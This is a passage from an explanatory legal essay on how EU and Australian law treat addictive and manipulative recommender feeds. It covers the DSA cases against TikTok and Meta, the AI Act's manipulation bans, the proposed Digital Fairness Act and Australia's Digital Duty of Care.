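- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable harm to users' physical and mental well-being.

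The examples in Article 25 mostly concern moments when a platform asks for a decision. They include making one answer more prominent, asking again after a refusal, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Nora's feed rarely asks her to decide anything, so the examples fit it poorly, even though Article 25 looks like the natural rule for a feed that steers people. The article also doesn't apply to practices covered by EU consumer or data protection law. An explanation under Article 27 would cover how the ranking works, but not its likely effect on her tastes.

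The rules on systemic risk have proved more useful against addictive design. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the DSA, which the Commission enforces against very large platforms. The findings concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode".

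TikTok's alleged breach included a failure to look for harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*, the Commission found that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted changes to the app's basic design, including disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

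In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. On 6 November it issued a second set about TikTok, which it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. These concern a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The Commission says this can damage mental health when the repeated videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

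An American court would find it much harder to treat the November case as purely about design. The February findings would make sense whatever TikTok's videos were about, but the rabbit hole is harmful only with certain subjects. Under the DSA, the Commission can examine design and content together, because the platform must assess how its whole service might cause harm. The Commission still has to prove that the combination is risky. Experiments on political videos found little effect from short exposure to slanted recommendations, but they don't establish what happens to a depressed teenager over several months.

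### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only when all of its elements are present, and the table applies them to the feed that led Nora to true crime.

| Element | Nora's feed |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Present, since a trained model produces the recommendations |
| A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Doubtful |
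| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Possible, if the feed changed her viewing enough |
| An appreciable loss of her ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, since she could see and skip each video |
| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Possible for an evening's viewing, but a taste isn't a decision |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Absent unless she lost a great deal of sleep or suffered in some other way |

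The second element causes the most difficulty. Flashing a shape for a thousandth of a second, as in the octagon experiment, is clearly a subliminal technique. Nora saw every video in full, though she may not have noticed that repetition was changing her. It is unclear whether a technique operates beyond someone's consciousness when she perceives the material but not its effect. The Act's preamble widens the idea of manipulation somewhat by including techniques that people know about but can't control or resist.

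It is also unclear who would have to act "purposefully". Under the preamble, nobody has to intend significant harm, and the article covers effects as well as objectives, but "purposefully" still describes the technique. An engineer who ranks videos by watch time does so to keep people watching, and that purpose may not be enough. It would be easier to apply the ban to a company that compared two rankings and kept one because it shifted users' tastes.

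The concept of deception adds little to the analysis, because the platform made no claim through the feed. The feed also doesn't fit the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, but that alone doesn't make it manipulative.

A companion ban, in Article 5(1)(b), does not require a particular technique. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so it better fits a feed that exploits children's weaker self-control, though it too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Because both bans depend mainly on impaired choice and also require harm, a feed that quietly changes an adult's tastes without hurting her would probably be lawful under either.

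### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Under the general test in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a regulator usually has to show that a practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decisions. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The Act would be the first EU consumer law to deal directly with features that maximise engagement, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*.

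The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* describes a shift from regulating what a business says to regulating how it designs its product. Breaking the proposal's rules on addictive design would be unfair in itself, so regulators would no longer have to prove a likely effect on anyone's decision. Users' main right would be to turn addictive features off. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* gives endless scrolling and video autoplay as examples.

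For these features, the proposal replaces the test of impaired choice with a test of lack of control. This makes enforcement easier, since checking for a switch is much simpler than measuring a distorted decision. But a switch helps only people who use it, and most participants in the Netflix trial had left autoplay on although they disliked it.

Several members of the European Parliament make the same criticism. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users. Her Social Democratic group wants recommendations to be non-personalised by default and addictive features to be turned on only after explicit consent. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so it could change.

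### Australia's choice of feed

Australia has gone further towards a general duty. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026, with a Senate vote of 36 to 23. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that online services will have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from content, conduct and platform features. The maximum fine will be 5% of global turnover or about A$109 million, whichever is greater. People who are harmed will also be able to sue.

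When communications minister Anika Wells introduced the bill, she said it was about "what platforms do on the internet" and not what people say there, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. That is only partly true, because the bill also requires platforms to protect children from content encouraging eating disorders. The opposition called the bill an attack on free speech. A duty to prevent harm can cover both design and content, as in the Commission's November case against TikTok, but the government then has to say which content is harmful.

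Under a separate measure, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. People who opt out will see posts from friends and accounts they follow. In September, most of the experts consulted for The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* said they would have preferred to keep recommendations off unless a user asked for them. They also noted that platforms had made the EU's existing opt-out hard to find, which a compulsory notification should help to prevent.

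The feed choice is not yet available. In early December the law still needed royal assent, the final formal step. Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* reports that the law would take effect 12 months after assent. The government plans to introduce the feed choice through regulations, so its details may change.

The choice will probably do more for new users than for existing ones, who would keep the accounts they had found through the algorithm.
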